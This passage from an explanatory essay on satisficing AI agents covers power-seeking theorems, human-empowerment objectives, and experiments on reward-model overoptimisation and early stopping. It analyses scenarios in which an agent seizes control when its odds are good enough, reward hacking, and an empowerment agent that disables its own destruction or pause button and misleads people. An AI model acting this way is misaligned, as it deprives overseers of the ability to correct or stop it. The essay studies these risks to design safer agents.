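Turner has claimed that no scheme based on expected utility avoids the tendency to seek power. Heitzig saw no formal proof, and suspected that the argument tacitly assumed a uniformly random choice among policies. SatisfIA's agents are meant to choose by explicit safety criteria, so he didn't see how the argument applied to them.

He was wrong about the assumption but largely right about the conclusion. The 2022 paper proves the inequality for any rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the options, under similar conditions on the sets of outcomes. Such a rule can favour options with higher expected utility, so the choice needn't be uniform. The theorem doesn't cover an agent with a safety criterion, because that agent can treat two options with the same expected utility differently.

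Suppose the Pac-Man satisficer always picks the acceptable ending that leaves it the least power. It then lets the ghost eat it whenever that ending meets the threshold. For a real agent, the equivalent might be letting people switch it off. The table shows how many of the six versions favour survival and how many favour death.

| Threshold | Random choice among acceptable endings | Least powerful acceptable ending |
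|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 survival, 0 death | 0 survival, 6 death |
| 3 | 2 survival, 0 death, 4 tied | 2 survival, 4 death |
| 7 | 4 survival, 2 death | 4 survival, 2 death |

With a threshold of 0 or 3, the criterion reverses the tendency. With a threshold of 7, it makes no difference because only one ending is acceptable. A modest threshold therefore doesn't prevent power-seeking by itself, but it leaves more than one acceptable ending, which allows a safety criterion to prevent it.

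However, the criterion has to detect power, which disordering potential may fail to do, since it could favour locking people in. It also has to be strict enough. If the agent in the factory example uses soft selection, and the one outcome without the factory is 100 times as likely to be chosen as each of the other 999, the agent still takes over the factory 999/1,099 ≈ 91% of the time. The counting argument can therefore still hold under soft selection, even though the theorem doesn't apply.

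### How general the tendency is

Philosophers still dispute whether agents with unknown goals would generally seek power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim that they would. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, so his results cover an agent with a capped utility but not satisficers in general. He models ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no utility function.

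In Tarsney's framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position allows everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. These results are fairly easy to prove, but he admits that real choices rarely have this form, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

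He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. For example, suppose there are four outcomes, and the agent can have one of two powers:

- A veto lets it rule out one outcome, leaving each of the others with probability 1/3.
- A boost lets it give one outcome probability 1/2, leaving each of the others with probability 1/6.

An agent that likes three outcomes equally and dislikes the fourth always gets an outcome it likes with the veto, but only 5/6 of the time with the boost. An agent that likes only one outcome gets it 1/3 of the time with the veto and 1/2 of the time with the boost. Which power is greater depends on how easily the agent is satisfied.

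The claim is more useful for predicting what agents will do if they have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects such a chance to tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless their prospects are already very good or the attempt would require large sacrifices. Where many agents hold each other in check, he thinks the claim may be of little use for predicting what they will do.

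The exception for good prospects matters for modest goals. Suppose an agent will certainly succeed at its task if it seizes control, and will certainly fail if it tries and is beaten. If it already has a 95% chance of success without seizing control, it should try only if its chance of winning is above 95%. An agent with an ambitious goal and only a 5% chance of success should try whenever its chance of winning is above 5%. A capped utility can therefore discourage risky attempts, though an attempt that takes few resources and is almost certain to work remains attractive.

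Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's power to get its way depends at least partly on the others being unable to stop it. The neighbour in the apple example is in this position.

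### Limiting the agent's power

Heitzig thinks measures of the agent's own power are an important class of safety criteria. They could estimate its resources, its capabilities or how much it could control at each step. One existing measure, empowerment, is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the states that follow. If the agent can choose with certainty which of eight states follows, its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Counting reachable states is impractical in a large world, so Heitzig's team was looking for approximations that an agent could compute step by step.

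A designer can use such a measure as a criterion or as a constraint, and the choice matters when the task conflicts with safety. With a criterion, the butler uses the measure only to choose among plans that fill the order. When the neighbour has a 60% chance of stopping the butler, none of those plans leaves the neighbour free, so even a perfect criterion can't prevent the butler from locking the door.

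A constraint becomes part of the order. Suppose the household adds a metric that is 1 if the butler locks anyone in and 0 otherwise, and requires its expected Total to be at most 0.01. The most apples the butler can expect is then

0.99 × 2.4 + 0.01 × 6 ≈ 2.44.

The butler can no longer meet the order for 2.5 apples, and it can report this before it leaves home. The household can then ask for fewer apples or talk to the neighbour. But somebody had to think of locked doors in advance. A general measure of power might also detect harms that nobody listed.

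Limiting only the agent's power has other problems. The agent might build a successor whose power the measure doesn't include, and even a weak agent can limit what people can do, for example by locking a door. Measuring what people can still do is a more direct approach.

### An agent that promotes human power

Heitzig has since taken up this approach with Ram Potham, an independent researcher. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an agent that tries to increase people's ability to reach their goals, whatever those are. The agent needs a model of how people would behave if they had various goals, but it doesn't try to learn which goals they actually have.

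For each goal that a person might have, let *V* be the probability that the person would reach it. The agent adds up the squares:

*X* = Σ *V*²,

and the person's power is log₂ *X* bits. A neighbour who can reliably get to any of eight places has a power of 3 bits, while one who can't leave the house has 0. Squaring rewards reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, but someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has *X* = 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and therefore 0 bits.

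To combine the power of several people, the agent computes a penalty that rises as people lose power. With the settings from their experiment, the penalty at each moment is

*D* = (Σ 1/*X*)^1.1,

where the sum runs over people. The agent adds up these penalties over the future, counting later ones for less, and chooses each action with probability proportional to the expected result raised to the power −5.

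Suppose the householder and the neighbour can each reach eight places for certain, so the sum is 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25. Locking the neighbour in would let the householder reach sixteen places but leave the neighbour with one, so the sum would be 1/16 + 1 ≈ 1.06. If only the next moment counts, the agent is almost 2,900 times as likely to leave the neighbour free as to lock the neighbour in.

This protection is weaker in a larger group. If three people have two options each, the sum is 1.5. Leaving one of them with a single option and giving the other two eight each lowers it to 1.25, so the agent prefers to do so. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, show how to strengthen the protection by replacing 1/*X* with 1/*X*^ξ. If everyone starts with two options, no gain to *k* other people can then make up for taking away one person's last choice, provided

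*k* ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

With a million other people, ξ has to be about 20.

In a small simulated grid, the 2025 agent had to help a person behind a locked door. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This is encouraging, but the task involved only one person, and the agent had nothing to gain from harming them.

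The agent may still seek power for itself. It could, for instance, share its discoveries with people who can't understand them, so that only the agent can use them. Heitzig and Potham also expect the agent to mislead people about one another's behaviour if correct beliefs would make those people less able to reach their goals.

In a simple model from the 2026 paper, the agent usually leaves a pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. If its help is valuable enough, it may disable the pause button too. The commenter feared something similar from the paperclip agent, but here the agent resists people in order to preserve their power.

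### Whether Heitzig has dropped his rule

The agent maximises only softly, with a strictness parameter β set to 5 in the experiment. Heitzig and Potham limit β partly to allow exploration and partly because their measure may miss subtle aspects of power, which a full maximiser might push to very undesirable levels.

The new agent technically follows SatisfIA's rule that a highly capable AI shouldn't maximise any function of the state of the world, but it is much harder to reconcile with the reasons for the rule. Unlike the agents SatisfIA set out to design, it has an objective of which more is always better, and it approaches an ordinary maximiser as β grows. Soft selection now determines everything the agent does, whereas in the earlier design it only chose among plans that already met a limited goal.

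Heitzig and Potham hope that promoting human power is safer than promoting a guessed utility function. This is plausible, since people can use their power to correct the agent's other mistakes. But that argument is about choosing a better objective, and the rule was supposed to apply however well people chose the objective.

Their 2026 paper also mentions an option closer to the earlier project. An agent could pursue some other task on the condition that its measure of long-term human power never falls, or never falls below its starting value. They warn that this condition may be impossible to meet, and they analyse only agents whose sole objective is human power.

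## Tests on trained systems

Most results so far are proofs, or calculations about worlds small enough to write down. Experiments on trained systems give less direct evidence, because few of them test a satisficer or an aspiration-based agent. Most test a system that still maximises a proxy, but not as hard as it could.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, which is only a proxy for what people think of the answers. Asking people at every stage would cost too much, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on about 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They could then optimise against a proxy and check the gold score at any point.

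The experiments used two optimisation methods. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised system and the original one. The change in gold score closely followed

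*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*,

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-*n* formula implies that the score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and loses its whole gain at twice that distance. If the peak came at 19 answers, the gain would be gone at about 8,000. The researchers chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then gave good predictions for up to 60,000.

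Larger proxy models and more training data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

None of these systems had a threshold or a range. Gao and colleagues instead tested a common restraint, a penalty for moving away from the original model. At any distance from that model, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

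Gao and colleagues found that the two methods used very different amounts of divergence to get the same improvement, but looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score. A designer who wanted one limit for both methods would therefore probably do better to limit the proxy score than the divergence. But the designer would still have to find the proxy score at which the gold score peaks, and the researchers could see that peak only because they had the gold scores.

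They also calculated what would happen if developers collected fresh judgements and retrained the proxy along the way, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest. If training covers the same total distance in *k* equal stages, the final gold score under reinforcement learning rises by

β*d* log *k*.

This assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage, which they didn't test.

The experiments leave out one source of over-optimisation, because people can prefer an answer that only looks good, while the gold model's scores are correct by definition. The experiments also used models from the GPT-3 series, which Gao and colleagues thought were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They thought the formulas might fail for systems that could.

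*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the pattern to methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. A correction that discouraged long answers didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how far a developer should optimise a proxy built from *M* comparisons, since the peak must depend on that number.

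### Stopping early

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens outside language models. They randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards for small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, and computed policies that pursued the proxy more and more strongly. The true reward ended below its peak in 19.3% of the experiments and at its peak in the rest.

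They explain this geometrically, describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is then a point, the possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then along that face. If the true reward is less than 90° from the proxy, the first stretch improves both. After the path turns at a face, the true reward may fall even though the proxy is still increasing.

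This suggests when to stop. The designer supplies θ, the largest angle by which the proxy's direction could be wrong. After each step, the algorithm divides the gain in the proxy by the distance the policy moved, and it stops when

gain per unit of distance < sin θ × (the gain with nothing in the way).

With θ = 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops when a step raises the proxy reward by less than half as much as an unobstructed step would. The path is then more than 60° from the proxy. The true reward could be another 30° away in the same plane, more than 90° from the path, in which case it would be falling.

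The rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but the agent lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world and its size. This happened because the rule stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ could start to fall, when the true reward would usually have kept rising. If θ is too large, the agent only loses more reward, but if it is too small, the result can be as bad as without stopping.

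Simon's satisficer stops at a certain value, whereas the rule from Karwowski and colleagues stops when progress becomes slow, whatever value the agent has reached. Using this rule doesn't require knowing how much is enough, but it does require knowing how wrong the proxy could be. The loss of reward was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward and therefore less risky to optimize.

### Choosing among sampled answers

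A developer can also leave a model unchanged and optimise only when it answers a question. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied best-of-*n* sampling and two variants. They compare this sampling to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize. The more answers the system draws, the more likely the answer with the highest proxy score is to have a score far above its real quality.

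They prove that, under fairly general conditions, as the number of answers grows, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. If it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold. This threshold limits how much the system optimises; it is not a value at which the system counts an answer as good enough. Because there is only one turning point, an algorithm can search for it efficiently.

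Their algorithm, HedgeTune, does this using a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. It can set *n* for ordinary best-of-*n*, or tune a soft version, which favours high-scoring answers without always taking the top one, or Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers. Best-of-Poisson nearly achieves the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and divergence from the original model, at least when proxy scores are uniformly distributed. Khalaf and colleagues report that HedgeTune found the hacking threshold in their tests and outperformed standard best-of-*n*.

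This again tests less optimisation. To see how a threshold or a range would compare, take an invented example in which an answer's true quality equals its proxy percentile up to the 95th, so an answer at the 80th percentile is worth 0.8, and any answer above the 95th is worthless.

| Rule | Answers drawn, on average | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Take one answer | 1 | 0.45 |
| Best of 4 | 4 | 0.62 |
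| Best of 20 | 20 | 0.32 |
| Best of 100 | 100 | 0.006 |
| First answer above the 69th percentile | 3.2 | 0.69 |
| First answer between the 85th and 95th percentiles | 10 | 0.90 |

The best *n* is four, and the best threshold is the 69th percentile. The range does much better than either because it excludes the worthless answers. A single answer is worthless 5% of the time, compared with about 16% for the first answer above the 69th percentile and about 19% for the best of four. But the range depends more on knowing where the worthless answers begin. If everything above the 90th percentile were worthless, the range would average 0.44 and the best of four 0.47.

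A designer could also use the scores that HedgeTune needs to decide where to put a range. Comparing the two methods on a real language model would take fairly few resources, and it would test the idea behind aspirations much more directly than tuning *n* does.

### Thresholds on some of the rewards

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses Simon's idea explicitly. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds. It doesn't retrain the model. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and SITAlign intervenes at each one:

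1. It takes a handful of likely next tokens from a baseline model.
2. For each token, it estimates the score that a complete answer would get on every reward.
3. It gives each secondary reward a weight λ, which is zero if the threshold is met with room to spare.
4. It picks a token with probability proportional to the baseline probability times exp[(*Q*₁ + λ₂*Q*₂ + …)/β], where *Q*₁ is the estimate for the main reward, the other *Q*s are the estimates for the secondary ones, and β controls how closely the system keeps to the baseline.

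SITAlign stops rewarding extra harmlessness once an answer comfortably meets the threshold, whereas a fixed weighted sum would keep rewarding it. With helpfulness as the main reward and a threshold on harmlessness, SITAlign beat the leading method for combining several rewards by 22.3% in win-or-tie rate for helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4. With a threshold on humour instead, the advantage was about 10%.

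The case for using a threshold comes from a smaller experiment. The language model Zephyr-7B wrote 20 answers to each of a set of prompts, and a reward model scored their harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 then judged whether each answer was harmless. It judged about 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, so *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* suggests −12 as a possible threshold.

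But the proportion of harmless answers kept growing as the score rose. The experiment therefore supports stopping at the threshold because a higher score is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that a higher score would do damage. GPT-4 also judged about one in ten of the answers above the threshold to be harmful, which may be far too many for a dangerous subject. SITAlign applies its thresholds to averages over possible continuations and approximates the weights to save time, so an individual answer can still fall below a threshold.

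The system as a whole is still a constrained maximiser. Its helpfulness score is also a proxy, and only the pull towards the baseline model limits how far the system optimises it. A real satisficer would also have a threshold for helpfulness.

### SatisfIA's attempts at learning

SatisfIA's first experiments tested aspirations directly. *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes them to a final-year bachelor's internship supervised by Heitzig, and *Aspiration-based Q-learning* reports the results. An ordinary Q-learning agent estimates the total reward that will follow each action, improves these estimates from experience, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

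At every step, the simplest variant aims for a value that is a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest. It maximises when λ = 1 and minimises when λ = 0. In a repeated bandit problem, the average reward rose linearly with λ, as expected. But when actions affect which state comes next, the relation can be nonlinear. In one small example, where the most an agent can get is 20, the agent gets 20λ², so a designer who set λ to 0.5 to get half the maximum would get only a quarter of it. Results from a simulated boat race also looked quadratic.

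The next variant aimed for a stated total and rescaled its aspiration after each step, as the planning algorithm does. Another version subtracted each reward from the aspiration instead. Subtraction worked better in the experiments, although it fails on the butler's bus trip.

The reason is that rescaling needs accurate estimates. A maximiser only has to know which action is best, so errors don't matter if they leave the order unchanged. Suppose the butler underestimates the yield of every plan in the apple market by half. A maximising butler still walks and buys six. A butler that aims for 2.5 apples chooses a mixture of plans that it expects to yield 2.5, but brings home 5.

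Something similar happened during training in the repeated bandit problem. The early estimates were too low, so the agents began by choosing maximising actions, whatever their target. They overshot, then compensated by avoiding rewards late in each run. The average eventually came close to the target, but reaching it this way is worrying for a design meant to avoid maximising.

A third variant learned two reference policies separately and used them as the ends of its range. After 100,000 training steps, both policies had settled in the bandit problem and the boat race, but the estimates of their rewards were still too low. After a million steps, the estimates had improved enough for rescaling to do as well as subtraction. In a third environment, an empty grid with an exit, the method still did poorly. This may be because one policy mostly learned about standing in a corner and the other about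 reaching the exit, so neither had reliable estimates for the states in between.

These experiments measured how close the agents came to the requested reward. They didn't measure performance on a separate true reward, so they provide no evidence about whether a target prevents over-optimisation.

The team decided that most of the trouble came from the learning algorithms rather than from aspirations. Heitzig switched to planning with a known world model, which worked much better and let the team study the decision rule by itself. But the switch set aside the problem of inaccurate estimates, which any agent in the real world will have.

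Work on SatisfIA since then has been mainly theory and small simulations. Dima and colleagues mention preliminary results suggesting that a learning version can work for a single metric. Heitzig also planned tests in simulated autonomous driving, but there seem to be no published tests of the design at that scale or on a large language model.

### Satisfying a system's existing wants

A recent forum proposal sounds similar to satisficing but addresses a different problem. It assumes that training has already given an AI an unintended preference, such as one for a high score from whatever grades its work. If satisfying that preference takes few resources, developers could do so as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control.

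In the proposal's main example, an AI wants a reward of 1 at the end of each task. The developers promise to give it that reward every time, with a small bonus for good work. As with a capped utility, an AI that expects to get what it wants has little reason to risk seizing control. But this depends on the AI trusting the developers. If it is only 90% sure that they will keep their promise, it has a reason to seize control whenever its chance of success is above about 90%.

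The proposal doesn't change how the AI makes decisions. The AI may still be a maximiser that behaves well because it has little left to gain. If it wanted as much reward as possible, no amount would be enough. It might also have a second, more ambitious want, which would drive its behaviour once the easier one was satisfied. An AI with a guaranteed reward might also stop trying hard.

Developers would also have to find out what the AI wants. Under the proposal, they could do this by offering it choices between certain and uncertain rewards on real tasks. In a small trial with Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly made a choice in one of two attempts and refused in the other. It's unclear whether the model has no such preferences or the method failed to reveal them.

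### Telling a system to stop

Many people will encounter thresholds and target ranges in instructions to a language model, such as "stop when the tests pass" or "keep the stock near 20". Roland Pihlakas and co-authors have built benchmarks for this kind of task, including BioBlue (2025), which tests whether language models can keep a quantity in range over a long run, as a body does with its temperature. The models succeeded throughout some runs, but in others they kept the quantity in range for a while and then began maximising it.

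An instruction is only one input to a system whose behaviour comes from training. If training mostly rewarded doing more, the system may interpret "stop at 20" correctly and still go past it. Decision transformers have the same weakness because the requested return is also only an input.

A decision rule that stops makes the limit part of how the system chooses its actions. SatisfIA's planning algorithm computes its probabilities from the aspiration at every step, so the target continues to apply however long the run is. For this reason, the project assumes that designers must write the core decision rule themselves rather than let it emerge from training. SITAlign is an intermediate case, in which a trained model proposes the tokens and a separate rule applies the thresholds.

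Early stopping ends the training, or the search for a better answer, but the resulting system may have no point at which it stops acting. For example, a language model from the peak of one of Gao and colleagues' curves could still keep counting its paperclips for ever.

SatisfIA's learning experiments exposed a weakness of written rules. A rule stops the agent at the right place only if the agent's estimates are right, and in a complex world those estimates will probably come from a trained system. A system can therefore fail by following a rule with wrong estimates, as well as by not following an instruction.
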